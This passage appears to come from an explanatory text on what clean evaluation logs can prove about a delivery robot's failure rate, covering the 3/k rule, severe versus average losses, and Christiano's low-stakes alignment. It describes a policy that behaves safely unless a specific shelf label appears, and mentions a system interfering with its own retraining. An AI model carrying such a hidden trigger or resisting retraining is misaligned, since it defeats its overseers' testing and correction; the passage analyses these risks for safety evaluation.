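At 95 per cent confidence, a clean record therefore rules out only failure rates above about 3/k. The limit is 1.5 per cent for the 200 episodes of log B and 0.15 per cent for the 2,000 episodes of log A. A single failure in log B would raise its limit to about 2.4 per cent. Showing that a policy fails in fewer than one delivery in a million would take about three million clean deliveries.

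The number of decisions in each episode does not change these limits. If we counted all 200,000 decisions in log B as independent, the limit would be about one failure in 67,000 decisions. But suppose 1 per cent of deliveries take place on a wet floor, where the robot skids at half its decisions. The failure rate is then 0.5 per cent of decisions, more than 300 times that limit, yet log B would still have a 13 per cent chance of containing no wet-floor deliveries.

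The 3/k rule applies to one policy chosen without looking at the record. For the best of 100 policies fixed in advance, the 3 becomes ln 100 + 3, or 7.6, and the limit for log B rises to 3.8 per cent. For the best policy in the whole class, with ln|H| = 50, the limit is 26 per cent. If none of the 40 warehouses in log A had a failure, the limit on the share of new warehouses with failures is about 7 per cent.

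### Average loss and severe failures

A bound on average loss permits rare, severe failures because many small losses and a few large ones can have the same average. Suppose one collision does as much harm as 10,000 dropped parcels. To keep losses between 0 and 1, we give a collision a loss of 1 and a dropped parcel a loss of 0.0001. The margin for a single policy in log A, 0.027, then allows additional harm equal to about 270 dropped parcels per delivery, or one collision every 37 deliveries. If we instead give every failure a loss of 1, the margin is the same, but a collision counts no more than a dropped parcel.

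A failure that depends on a condition absent from the log is even harder to rule out. Suppose a policy drives safely unless it sees a certain label on a shelf, and the label never appears in the log. Its recorded behaviour is identical to that of a policy that ignores the label, so no calculation from the log can distinguish the two. If new deliveries come from the same distribution as the old ones, the label must be rare, and 3/k limits how often it can cause a failure. If someone puts the label up later, the log provides no limit, and the importance weight is infinite, as it is for a fork that the old policy never took.

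Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *low stakes alignment* that averages are enough when the stakes are low, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much and we can retrain the system long before its errors add up to serious harm. When conditions change, the system does badly for a while, but retraining on new data corrects it, and the total harm done while it adapts stays small. Azuma's inequality and the bounds for online learners fit this case well. They cover only the histories that occurred, but those are the ones we care about in continuing use.

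Let c be the largest loss that any one decision can cause if all later decisions are good, r the number of decisions made before new data can affect the system, and N the number of decisions the system makes over its whole use. Christiano's goal is for the system's total loss to exceed that of a system that always acts as intended by at most order c × r × √N. Leaving out constants, if c is one dropped parcel and r is 1,000, the allowed excess is 0.1 parcels per decision after 100 million decisions and 0.01 after 10 billion. If c is instead one collision, counted as 10,000 dropped parcels, both figures are 10,000 times as large.

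Theory guarantees a shortfall of this kind for gradient descent when the loss is convex, which it isn't for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar for them, but on heuristic grounds. The argument also needs a training signal that reflects how bad each decision's consequences really are, and a system that cannot interfere with its own retraining or cause irreversible harm before the next update. Even when the stakes are low, if people can't understand what the system is doing, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which produces an error that anyone would correct.
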